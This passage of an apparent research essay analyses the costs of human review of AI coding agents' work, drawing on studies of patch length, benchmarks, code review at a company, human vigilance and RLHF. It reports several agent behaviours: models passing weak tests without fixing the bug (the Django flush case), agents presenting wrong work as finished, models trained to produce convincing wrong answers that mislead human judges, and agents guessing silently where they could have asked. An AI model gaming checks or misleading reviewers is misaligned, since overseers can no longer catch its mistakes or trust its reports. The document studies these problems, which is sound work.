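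Longer checks can still save time. If checking takes the same fraction of the job's length, an eight-hour job needs a little over two hours of checking and saves nearly six. Checking becomes a problem when it grows faster than the work it replaces, or when nobody has two hours to do it.

### Longer patches

Wang and colleagues compared the length of agents' patches (sets of code changes) with that of the patches human developers wrote for the same bugs. They used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people screened for quality, and counted only the bugs each model fixed. They removed new files, changes to tests and anything not written in Python, then divided the number of characters in the agent's patch by the number in the developer's.

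For every model, more than 15% of the successful patches were over 1.5 times as long as the human patch. The average length ratio was largely unrelated to the share of bugs a model fixed, and it tended to be higher for more recent models. So agents got better at fixing these bugs, but their patches didn't get closer in length to human ones.

The researchers had two small language models label the longer patches to find out what made them longer. Both models flagged wordy code in around 60% of these patches, changes beyond what the bug required in 50% to 65%, and code that guards against unlikely errors in 20% to 30%.

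None of this evidence comes from timing reviewers. The bug fixes are also short. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) lists a patch length of 14 lines per task for SWE-bench Verified, so a patch 50% longer adds only about seven lines. Some wordy code is also easier to follow than a compact version. Changes beyond the request probably take longer to check than wordy code of the same length, since the developer has to decide whether she wants each one.

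The ratio understates the burden in other ways. A reviewer also receives the new files and tests that Wang and colleagues removed. Newer benchmarks also have larger tasks, with 170 lines per task in SWE-bench Pro and 701 in DeepSWE. If agents' everyday tasks are growing in the same way, their size will add far more to checking time than wordiness does.

### Tests written by the same agent

Agents often return tests along with their code, but a passing test is weak evidence when the same agent wrote both. The developer still has to read the code. Suppose she wants a discount code to apply once per order, but the agent takes her request to mean once per visit. It writes code that does this and a test that checks for it. The test passes, and the bug comes back when a customer returns to an unfinished order the next day.

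How much a passing test should reassure her depends on how often it would have failed on wrong code. If correct code always passes, the chance that code is right once it has passed is

P(right | pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − t))

where p is the agent's success rate and t is the share of wrong changes that the tests catch. With p = 0.8, independent tests that catch 70% of wrong changes would cut the chance of a mistake from 20% to 7%. Tests that share the agent's misunderstandings and catch only 10% would cut it to 18%, so she would have to check almost as carefully as before. As Wang and colleagues point out, she also has to check whether the tests match what she wanted, which gives her more to read.

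An agent finishing a task and passing its own tests is weak evidence that the work is right. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of handing in wrong work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 attempts at 50 tasks by four models. One model submitted work in every attempt, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

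Human-written tests can also miss mistakes. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes an example from the web framework Django. Programs often hold text back and print it in batches, and "flushing" forces the waiting text out. Users had reported that Django's flush command had no effect. A small coding model left the command broken and instead made the program flush after every piece of text it wrote. Django's own test writes some text, calls the command, writes more text, and then checks whether a flush happened at any point. It passed because writing the text had triggered a flush. When Gao cleared the record of flushes just before calling the command, the test failed. The patch also caused crashes on outputs that accept text but can't flush, which had worked before.

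This example involves one bug and a small model, but Wang and colleagues found signs of a wider problem. They had two language models compare successful patches with the human-written ones, and both models reported a difference in behaviour in 57% of cases, even though every patch had passed the benchmark's tests. A difference isn't always a mistake, since a bug report can leave several reasonable choices open, but the developer would still want to know about it, and she can't learn of it from a passing test.

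### A company that doubled its pull requests

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to checking when a mid-sized software company produced more code. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year, and the company put no limit on spending for AI tools. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

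By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI probably caused only part of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that output rose to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company also had more developers. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

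| | Earlier | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. By a rough calculation from these figures, the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew about 1.7-fold, not much more than the number of reviewers did, while the number without one grew about fourfold.

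Careful human review therefore became the bottleneck, and the company kept its output growing by letting most of the extra code skip it. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from the first change to the end of the process. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, the figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because fewer were waiting for a person. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

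The length of the changes doesn't fully explain the delays. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. Those the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end of the process. Reviewers also left about 9% more comments on them, although they didn't ask for more rounds of revision. This fits the idea that reviewers have more to reconstruct when no colleague did the reasoning. But the 20% figure measures elapsed time, not reading time, and the AI-written changes may have been harder in ways the data doesn't record.

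Checking less doesn't seem to have hurt the company right away. The share of pull requests it merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Once the researchers adjusted for how busy the author of an AI-written change was, that author was no more likely to follow the change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier human review caught few problems, in which case dropping it saved effort.

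These measures are weak evidence of quality, though. Review has become more lenient, which can keep the merge rate high. People don't undo a change until they notice its fault, and the data doesn't cover outages or code that has become hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly. In the cost formula, the company held down v by checking less, and nobody measured what happened to d, the share of mistakes that reviewers catch.

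The study can't show whether better agents made checking harder, either. Three new generations of models came out while developers were rapidly increasing their use of AI, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the two. When they tested an invented release date, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Their findings are therefore about the effects of more output, regardless of which model produced it.

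Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people accounted for most of it.

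### Can agents do the checking?

If human attention is the limit, agents could check the work too. The company in He and colleagues' study used AI reviewers on 84% of its pull requests, but the study doesn't measure how many mistakes they caught.

Cuadron and Gupta, who work at Amazon, directly tested how well agents check work. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, turns 280 stretches of development history from 140 open-source Python projects into chains of 20 requests each. Each request comes in a fresh conversation, and the agent works on the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests, based on the developers' own tests, check the work after every request. The agent never sees the results, and the next request arrives whether or not the last one succeeded. The researchers ran ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and varied the code each request started from and who checked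 the work.

| Condition | Average result |
|---|---|
| One request at a time | 95% of requests completed |
| Next request on the agent's own code, known to be correct | About 1 point lower than on the developers' code |
| Next request after a mistake nobody noticed | Fails 18 points more often |
| Chain of 20 requests with no feedback | 51% of chains correct at the end |
| Chain with one "verification failed" message after each failed request | 59% of chains correct at the end |
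| Agent judging whether finished work is correct | Right 53% of the time |

The fall from 95% to 51% reflects small risks adding up over 20 requests. An agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each request would get through all 20 without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). The agents did so in about 40% of attempts, and the rest of the 51% came from chains in which a later request happened to repair the damage.

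Better evidence that mistakes spread is that the request after an unnoticed mistake failed 18 percentage points more often. Part of that gap exists because hard requests tend to come together. But agents attempting the same requests failed 9 to 19 points less often on the developers' correct code than on the faulty code, so the unnoticed mistake caused many of the extra failures. The effect of a single mistake is smaller when the paper counts every earlier request that was still failing, however far back. Averaged over the ten models, success was about 94% with no earlier requests still failing, 88% with one, 82% with two and 74% with three or more. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, agents also broke a previously passing test while working on a later request, usually a test of their own earlier work.

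This means the timing of a check matters as well as its length. If the developer checks each change before asking for the next one, she has only that change to examine, but if she waits until after 20 requests, she may find a mistake in the third change that half of the later ones rely on.

Agents did badly as reviewers. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 finished pieces of work, half correct and half wrong, without knowing which model had written them. Seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work. The other three were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. Strictness doesn't help much if a reviewer rejects correct and wrong work at almost the same rate. Suppose 5 of every 100 changes are wrong. A reviewer that rejects half of the correct changes would send back about 48 of them and, given how poorly the models told the two apart, at most about three of the wrong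 ones. The developer would then have to look through some 50 changes to find three mistakes.

The test was hard because every wrong piece of work came from an agent that had submitted it as finished, so the easy mistakes were already gone. Agents might do much better at reviewing rough drafts, or when they know more about the project. But a person could safely stop checking only if a second agent caught the mistakes that survive the first agent's own testing.

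A little outside information helped more. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try once more. The share of correct chains rose by 1 to 22 points, depending on the model, and requests that followed a repaired mistake failed no more often than others. However, the extra round also raised the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 points. Rare false alarms did little harm. Telling the agent that one correct piece of work in ten was wrong lowered the share of correct chains by at most 2 points. Specific feedback helped most, and naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of repeating that something was wrong.

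So a person may not need to review everything to be useful. Someone who runs the program and sees a problem can report it without finding the cause. But in the experiment, the message came from hidden tests that were always right and took up no one's time. In real work, a person has to notice the failure, and the time that takes is part of v.

Better models did reduce the need for checking. Claude Opus 4.8 got 39% of chains right without feedback, and Claude Opus 5.5, released about four months later, got 67%. After a single message, Opus 4.8 repaired 36% of newly failing tests by the next request, and Opus 5.5 repaired 60%. Someone using the newer model would have fewer mistakes to find and would get more out of reporting each one, although even the best model left a third of its chains broken.

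The benchmark is also limited because many of its projects are small, all of them are in Python, and language models wrote the requests. Its hidden tests can't measure whether code is readable or does what a user would have wanted, so the benchmark probably leaves out some of the hardest things to check.

### When checking stays cheap

Checking doesn't have to take longer as the work grows. In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant checks every step of a formal proof, so a mathematician can accept a thousand-page proof as easily as a one-page proof, provided it proves the right theorem. She still has to read the statement of the theorem to make sure it means what she intended, but a longer proof doesn't make the statement longer.

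*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that do scientific research and finds that the clearest recent successes pair the model with an automatic check of this kind. In FunSearch, a language model proposes programs and a separate evaluator runs and scores them, which has led to new mathematical results. AlphaTensor, a system that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, accepts only answers that are algebraically valid. Such checks are rare elsewhere in research. Of the 24 systems Ding and colleagues examined in detail, 83% had published their code, but only 38% had published the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result.

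Checking also doesn't have to take longer when people can see or measure the result, like the running time of the script in METR's pilot. The developer can reload the checkout page with a discount code and look at the price, which takes a few seconds whether the agent changed 12 lines or 400.

She or a colleague can also write tests before the agent starts. This takes time at the beginning, but she can run the same tests on every later version, and the agent's misunderstandings won't have shaped them. The tests have to be out of the agent's reach, as they were in BOBA-Bench, or it could change them so that its work passes.

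In all of these cases, the amount of checking depends on how many things the person needs to be true, not on how much the agent wrote. A quick check covers only what somebody thought to include. Checking the price on the checkout page doesn't show whether the finance team's nightly report is correct, so the developer needs another test for that and has to remember that the report exists.

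## Why are a better agent's mistakes harder to catch?

A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes, but the person checking its work may notice a smaller share of them, which lowers the detection rate d. This can happen because the agent has already fixed the most obvious mistakes, because people look less carefully when mistakes are rare, or because training has taught the model to give wrong answers that look right.

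### What self-checking leaves behind

Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer gives an agent 100 jobs and it gets 50 of them wrong. Forty of the mistakes are obvious, such as a checkout page that no longer loads, and 10 are subtle, such as a discount that comes out slightly too high when a customer returns part of an order. She notices 95% of the obvious mistakes and 40% of the subtle ones. A newer version tests its own work before handing it over, which removes 90% of the obvious mistakes and 20% of the subtle ones.

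| Per 100 jobs | Without self-checking | With self-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious mistakes handed over | 40 | 4 |
| Subtle mistakes handed over | 10 | 8 |
| All mistakes handed over | 50 | 12 |
| Mistakes she catches | 42 | 7 |
| Mistakes she misses | 8 | 5 |
| Detection rate | 84% | 58% |

The agent hands over 76% fewer mistakes, but the number she misses falls by only 37.5%. She still catches 95% of the obvious mistakes and 40% of the subtle ones, but the share of mistakes that are subtle, w, has risen from one fifth to two thirds. This lowers her overall detection rate, d = 0.95(1 − w) + 0.40w.

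She is still much better off. With 10 minutes of checking and the other times from the discount-bug example, the expected time per job falls from 52 minutes to 28.5. It would have fallen to about 24 if the detection rate hadn't changed. As long as the agent's fixes don't break anything else, self-checking alone can't increase the number of mistakes she misses, because it only removes mistakes.

The detection rate falls only if the mistakes that are easy for the agent to avoid are also easy for the developer to catch. Suppose the agent instead removed 20% of the obvious mistakes and 90% of the subtle ones. It would hand over 33 mistakes, of which she would miss about 2. It would score 67% on its own, compared with 88% for the other agent, but she would miss fewer mistakes. If she loses more than about seven hours to each missed mistake, she should prefer the agent with the lower score.

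Unfortunately, AI systems and people do seem to find the same mistakes easy to catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. The strongest caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest, so the 20% in the example may be too low for the best systems. However, an agent may find errors in its own work harder to spot than errors in somebody else's paper.

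People also catch large mistakes more often than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were wrong by two points, 41% of those wrong by three and 55% of those wrong by four.

Omissions can get past both AI and human checkers. An agent that fixes the checkout page but misses the finance team's report leaves no faulty line for a reviewer to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. He didn't count false alarms, so the catch rates may overstate the performance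 of systems that flag a lot. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people reading models' written reasoning also had the most trouble detecting omissions.

Self-checking may remove fewer mistakes than the example assumes, since Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' own tests barely reduced the amount of wrong work. Models can also be much more likely to approve a wrong answer than to reject a right one. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The main danger is therefore that users receive wrong answers that the model has approved.

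Human reviewers also miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which researchers gave peer reviewers papers with known faults. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses helped only a little. By that standard, it is not pessimistic to assume that reviewers catch 40% of subtle mistakes. The same survey describes agents that reviewed 72 student research projects and reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. That would leave the hardest judgements to people.

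### When mistakes become rare

The developer might also catch a smaller share of mistakes of every kind once mistakes became rare. Psychologists studied this problem in people who supervise machines long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for failures, which people do badly. She cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

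Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments that followed in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). People monitored automation less closely when other tasks competed for their attention. This happened to both experts and novices, and simple practice didn't fix it. People also followed wrong advice from automated aids and overlooked problems that the aids hadn't flagged. A developer who runs five agents while answering messages works under much the same conditions.

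Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested the effect of rarity alone in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). People looked for a particular kind of object among others, and they missed a much larger share of the targets when few images contained one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues review later research in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026). They report that changing only how often targets appear can raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%, and that radiologists and airport screeners show patterns similar to those of untrained people.

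Most of the effect comes from people demanding more evidence before they report a target, while their ability to tell targets from other objects stays about the same. Suppose a reviewer flags 84% of wrong changes and 16% of correct ones. If only 5 changes in 100 are wrong, she raises about 15 false alarms to find 4 mistakes, so she may start flagging a change only when she is surer. In the standard statistical model of such decisions, if she cuts her false alarms to 7% of correct changes, she catches only 69% of the wrong ones. Her ability to judge code is the same, and accepting the lower detection rate may even be a sensible way to save time.

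People also give up searching sooner when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed misses of the rare targets mainly to lapses of attention. The remedy depends on the cause, because asking a reviewer to lower her threshold won't help if her mind is elsewhere.

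These results may apply to reading an agent's work, because the frequencies are similar. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed, a low frequency meant anything from 1% to 30%, and Cuadron and Gupta's agents failed about 5% of requests when they did one at a time. The effect also appears outside security and medicine. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images for AI development missed more targets as the targets became rarer. In one condition where 10% of images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and combining several people's judgements increased the miss rate. A majority vote among reviewers would also miss any mistake that most of them miss.

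But the tasks are very different. People in search experiments know what they are looking for and spend seconds on each image. The developer doesn't know what form a mistake will take and spends minutes or hours on a change. The rarity of mistakes might affect her less, because she can run the program as well as read the code, or more, because there are many more places to look and she can stop at any point.

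The experiments also differ from a developer's work in the feedback people get. According to Caruso and colleagues, several experiments, including one on road hazards and another on abnormal blood cells, found the effect only when people learned whether each decision had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people became more willing to report the rare item. A developer sees that most accepted changes seem to work, learns about some missed mistakes weeks later, and never hears about others. The effect therefore probably has the same direction when people check an agent's work, but we can't infer its size from the search experiments, none of which tested people checking agents.

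Software teams could try some remedies from that research, but they have drawbacks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tested several ways of helping people find rare targets, including making them work in pairs and slowing them down. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. A team could imitate this by planting known mistakes among an agent's changes, but reviewers would spend more time on correct work.

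### Trusting an agent too much

Catching a smaller share of a better agent's mistakes doesn't have to mean that the person relies on it too much. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who decides how long to check a draft. In the symbols of the cost formula, the chance of finding a mistake that is there is

d = 1 − e^(−v/κ)

where v is the checking time and κ is the average time it takes to find a mistake. Every extra minute of checking is less likely to find anything than the one before, so the worker should stop when another minute costs more than it is expected to save. Doing the calculus gives a best detection rate of

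d = 1 − q*/q, with q* = κ / (L − f)

where q is the agent's error rate (1 − p), and f and L are the costs of a caught and a missed mistake, as before. If q is below q*, the worker shouldn't check at all.

Lijo uses κ = 5 minutes, f = 10 and L = 600, which makes q* about 0.85%. The worker should then catch 98% of the agent's mistakes when it is wrong half the time, but only 58% when it is wrong 2% of the time. Either way, about 0.85 mistakes per 100 drafts get through. A better agent therefore makes this worker faster but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the agent is good enough to go unchecked. This exact balance depends on the assumed detection formula, and Lijo's tests with other formulas didn't reproduce it.

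In the model, a worker relies too much on the agent when she underestimates how often it makes mistakes. If she thinks it makes a tenth of the mistakes it really makes, she checks less and finishes about 12 minutes sooner, but ten times as many mistakes get through. Once the time somebody spends dealing with them is included, the total time per job rises by about 33 minutes. If she instead thinks the agent makes ten times as many mistakes as it does, the total rises by only about 7 minutes.

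Lijo tested part of this by having AI reviewers check drafts containing nine figures from companies' financial filings. When he told a reviewer that the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment confirms the theoretical model's logic for one AI system following instructions about costs, but it is little evidence of how people behave.

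People can easily misjudge an agent's reliability, because a run of correct results proves less than it seems to. After 30 correct results in a row, the developer can be 95% confident only that the agent's error rate is below about 10%. To be equally confident that it is below Lijo's 0.85%, she would need to check 352 drafts and find no mistakes. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that the number of cases needed to audit whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy also grows without limit as errors become rare. An upgrade makes this worse, because she has to decide how far to trust the new agent before she has seen much of its work.

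Small experiments with chatbots suggest that overreliance is common. In an exploratory study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT's first response was wrong 13 times, and the participant's final answer agreed with it nine of those times. The study was too small to estimate a rate. People also don't always act on the mistakes they notice. The experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with the altered ratings but rarely changed their own ratings of the videos. Similarly, a developer may suspect something is wrong with a change but merge it anyway.

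### Training on human approval

AI companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the company trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This works well when people can recognise a good answer, but when they can't, it rewards answers that look good, whether or not they are right.

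Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes mistakes harder to catch. They used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. For the reading task, they tried two versions of the second model, one trained on judgements of answers to similar questions and one trained on the public's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they imitated a hurried reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

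The researchers then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. They all earned more for correct judgements and weren't told which version of the model they were judging.

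| Task and type of training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | All judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely got better at either task, but people approved their answers more often. On questions that both the earlier and later versions got wrong, the share of mistakes people caught fell from 59% to 35% and from 53% to 30% in the two reading tests, and from 70% to 52% in programming. People put in at least as much effort, spending slightly longer on the later version's programs and writing slightly more tests for them.

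After training, the wrong answers were harder to catch with people's usual checks. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote, and they were harder to read because they had fewer separate functions and a more tangled structure.

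Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original training code cut each story so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was not given the story. Training could therefore hardly reward correct answers, and the main way left to raise the score was to argue convincingly. When they gave both models the full story and used a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the score no longer went up while accuracy went down.

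This objection to the reading results is strong but not conclusive. Chandna and colleagues reran only the reading test with general preferences, and they didn't repeat the part with human judges. They found less severe cuts in the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were too long, and said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues argued that such cuts are common in training software and that real judges don't have time to read long documents either. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the experiment exaggerates its size.

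The programming result may be the most relevant one for coding agents, although the training rewarded programs for passing weak tests rather than for human approval. Using weak tests is a plausible shortcut in training an agent to write software. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. The danger seems to come from training on any check that a wrong answer can pass, so better checks during training should reduce it.

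Later studies support parts of this account without repeating the whole experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test based on shopping advice, RLHF also made four kinds of misleading language more common, including empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true statements that create a false impression. These results don't show whether readers catch fewer errors. *RLHS* (2025) traces the problem partly to timing, since people usually rate advice before they find out how it turned out. Models trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome did better than those trained with ordinary RLHF on every measure in the study.

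*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies the argument to agents that do AI safety research. It argues that training on flawed human judgements will leave the errors that human reviewers tend to miss. It also argues that agents will make mistakes people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. These arguments are theoretical, and the paper's prediction that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than human research has not been tested.

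Convincing text doesn't always mislead, however. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. They accepted no more wrong advice when the system quoted the relevant evidence and explained how it supported the verdict than when it gave no explanation. Earlier studies had found that smooth general summaries could mislead people, so the form of an explanation seems to matter. Quoted evidence gives the reader something to check, though a system could still mislead by quoting selectively.

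### Can fewer mistakes outweigh a lower detection rate?

A lower detection rate harms the user only if the share of mistakes she misses grows by a larger factor than the number of mistakes shrinks. In the self-checking example, the share she misses grows 2.6 times, from 16% to 42%, but the number of mistakes falls by about three quarters, so fewer get past her.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people accepted wrong answers 1.5 to 1.6 times as often after the model was trained. If that effect were real and a new model were that much more convincing, it would need to make a third to two fifths fewer mistakes for people to miss the same number. Several generations of models could easily achieve that reduction, but a single upgrade might not.

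Accounting for the rarity of mistakes makes the trade-off in the self-checking example closer. The agent's mistakes fall from 50 in 100 jobs to 12, which is similar to the difference between common and rare targets in the search experiments. Suppose the developer's threshold shifts as much as it would for someone whose miss rate rises from 10% to 30%. In the standard model, she then catches 81% of obvious mistakes instead of 95%, and 16% of subtle ones instead of 40%. She misses 7.5 of the 12 mistakes, so almost as many reach the live shop as when the agent made 50 and she missed 8. Her average time per job still falls from 52 minutes to about 32, because she has far fewer mistakes to repair.

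This calculation assumes that rarity reduces detection as much as it does in the laboratory, which may overstate the effect. It also counts all missed mistakes equally, though subtle ones may take longer to trace.

Users can also miss more mistakes as accuracy improves if a model starts answering questions it used to decline, because they notice a refusal but may overlook a wrong answer. Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, declines 50 and gets 10 wrong, while its successor answers 70 correctly, declines 5 and gets 25 wrong. A user who misses 40% of wrong answers would miss 4 from the first model and 10 from the second, even though the second model's own accuracy is 30 points higher.

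Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, 2024) found this kind of change when they compared 32 models from three families, including OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-editing tasks. Larger models with more training on instructions and feedback gave more correct answers, but they also gave plausible wrong answers much more often where early models had avoided the question. People who judged the answers frequently overlooked errors, including on questions they considered hard. Users could not safely assume at any level of difficulty that either the model would be right or a person would notice that it was wrong.

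That is the closest test of whether stronger models' mistakes are harder for people to catch, but it uses short answers from models released by 2023, whereas agents' work is longer and people can often run it. There seems to be no published experiment in which human reviewers look for faults in finished work from agents of different strengths without knowing which agent produced it, though research on agents is growing so quickly that one could easily exist. Cuadron and Gupta used AI reviewers, and He and colleagues' company data doesn't record which mistakes reviewers missed.

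## Why do agents go ahead when they should ask?

Some of the mistakes a reviewer has to catch begin before the agent writes any code, when it fills a gap in the request with a guess. Suppose a developer asks the agent to let customers cancel an order from their account page, but doesn't say how late they can do it. The agent assumes they can cancel until the parcel arrives. It works for 40 minutes and adds a button, refund code, a confirmation email and tests, but doesn't mention the assumption in its summary.

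The tests pass because they check for what the agent assumed. The developer tries the page for 15 minutes before she notices that a customer can cancel a parcel that is already on a van. She spends 5 minutes explaining that customers can cancel only before an order ships. The agent now checks whether the order's status is "shipped", but the warehouse updates that status once a night, so a customer can still cancel a parcel that left in the morning. She needs another 15 minutes to find this and 5 more to explain that she meant customers can cancel only before packing starts.

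The two misunderstandings have taken up 40 minutes of her time. If the agent had asked at the start whether the deadline was for packing, dispatch or delivery, she could have answered in about 3 minutes. This is the clarification spiral that Wang and colleagues describe.

### When a question is worth asking

Whether the agent should ask depends on three quantities:

- c is the agent's confidence in its guess, as a probability;
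- W is what a wrong guess costs the user;
- q is what a question costs the user.

If the agent guesses, the user loses (1 − c)W on average. If it asks, she loses q, assuming that her answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − c)W > q

which is the same as asking when c is below 1 − q/W.

Suppose a question takes 3 minutes of the user's time. If the agent guesses the wording of a cancel button wrong, the user loses about 5 minutes, since she will see the mistake at once and can easily change it. The break-even confidence for guessing is 1 − 3/5, or 40%. A wrong guess about the cancellation deadline loses her 40 minutes, so the break-even confidence is 92.5%. An agent that is 80% sure of each should guess the wording and ask about the deadline.

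W tends to grow with the length of the job, because the agent builds more work on the guess before anyone checks it. It also grows when mistakes are harder to catch. In the discount-bug example, the developer lost an average of 110 minutes to each of the newer agent's wrong fixes, because she missed 40% of them. With a loss that large, the agent needs to be 97% sure before it guesses. So an agent that people trust with longer work should need more confidence before guessing.

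A stronger agent may also guess better, by reading more of the code and working out what the user probably wants. But if a wrong guess sets the user back eight times as much, as it does between the button and the deadline, the agent has to guess wrong an eighth as often for the user to lose no more than before. Long jobs also tend to contain several gaps. An agent that is 90% sure about each of five independent guesses has only a 59% chance of getting them all right.

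The rule depends on c being accurate. If the agent is 95% confident about the deadline but right only 70% of the time, it expects guessing to waste 2 minutes of the user's time on average, when the real average is 12.

The rule also assumes that the user can answer. If only half of the agent's questions get a useful answer, it is worth asking about the deadline only when the agent is less than 85% confident, and never worth asking about the button.

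### Why training favours guessing

Benchmark designers usually give the agent complete instructions and score only the final result. For SWE-bench Verified, reviewers removed bug reports that were too vague to act on. That made the test a fairer measure of programming, but it also removed the tasks where a good question would have helped. Wang and colleagues point out that a pass rate doesn't show how well the agent and the user came to understand each other.

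Researchers also train agents on tasks of this kind, with automatic checks that reward a correct result. Suppose an agent in training is 30% sure of its guess and nobody is there to answer questions. It earns the reward 30% of the time if it guesses and never if it stops to ask. Guessing is the better choice at any confidence above zero, because a wrong guess is scored no worse than a question. This kind of training can't teach an agent to ask when W is high, because the reward doesn't depend on W.

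The evidence that training causes agents to go ahead without asking is indirect, because a proper test would need two models that differ only in whether they had users to ask during training. Some benchmark designers have begun to include the user in their tests. *SWE-Together* (2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from real conversations between people and coding agents, partly because earlier tests rarely measured how much effort the user had to put in.

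### Can agents tell when something is missing?

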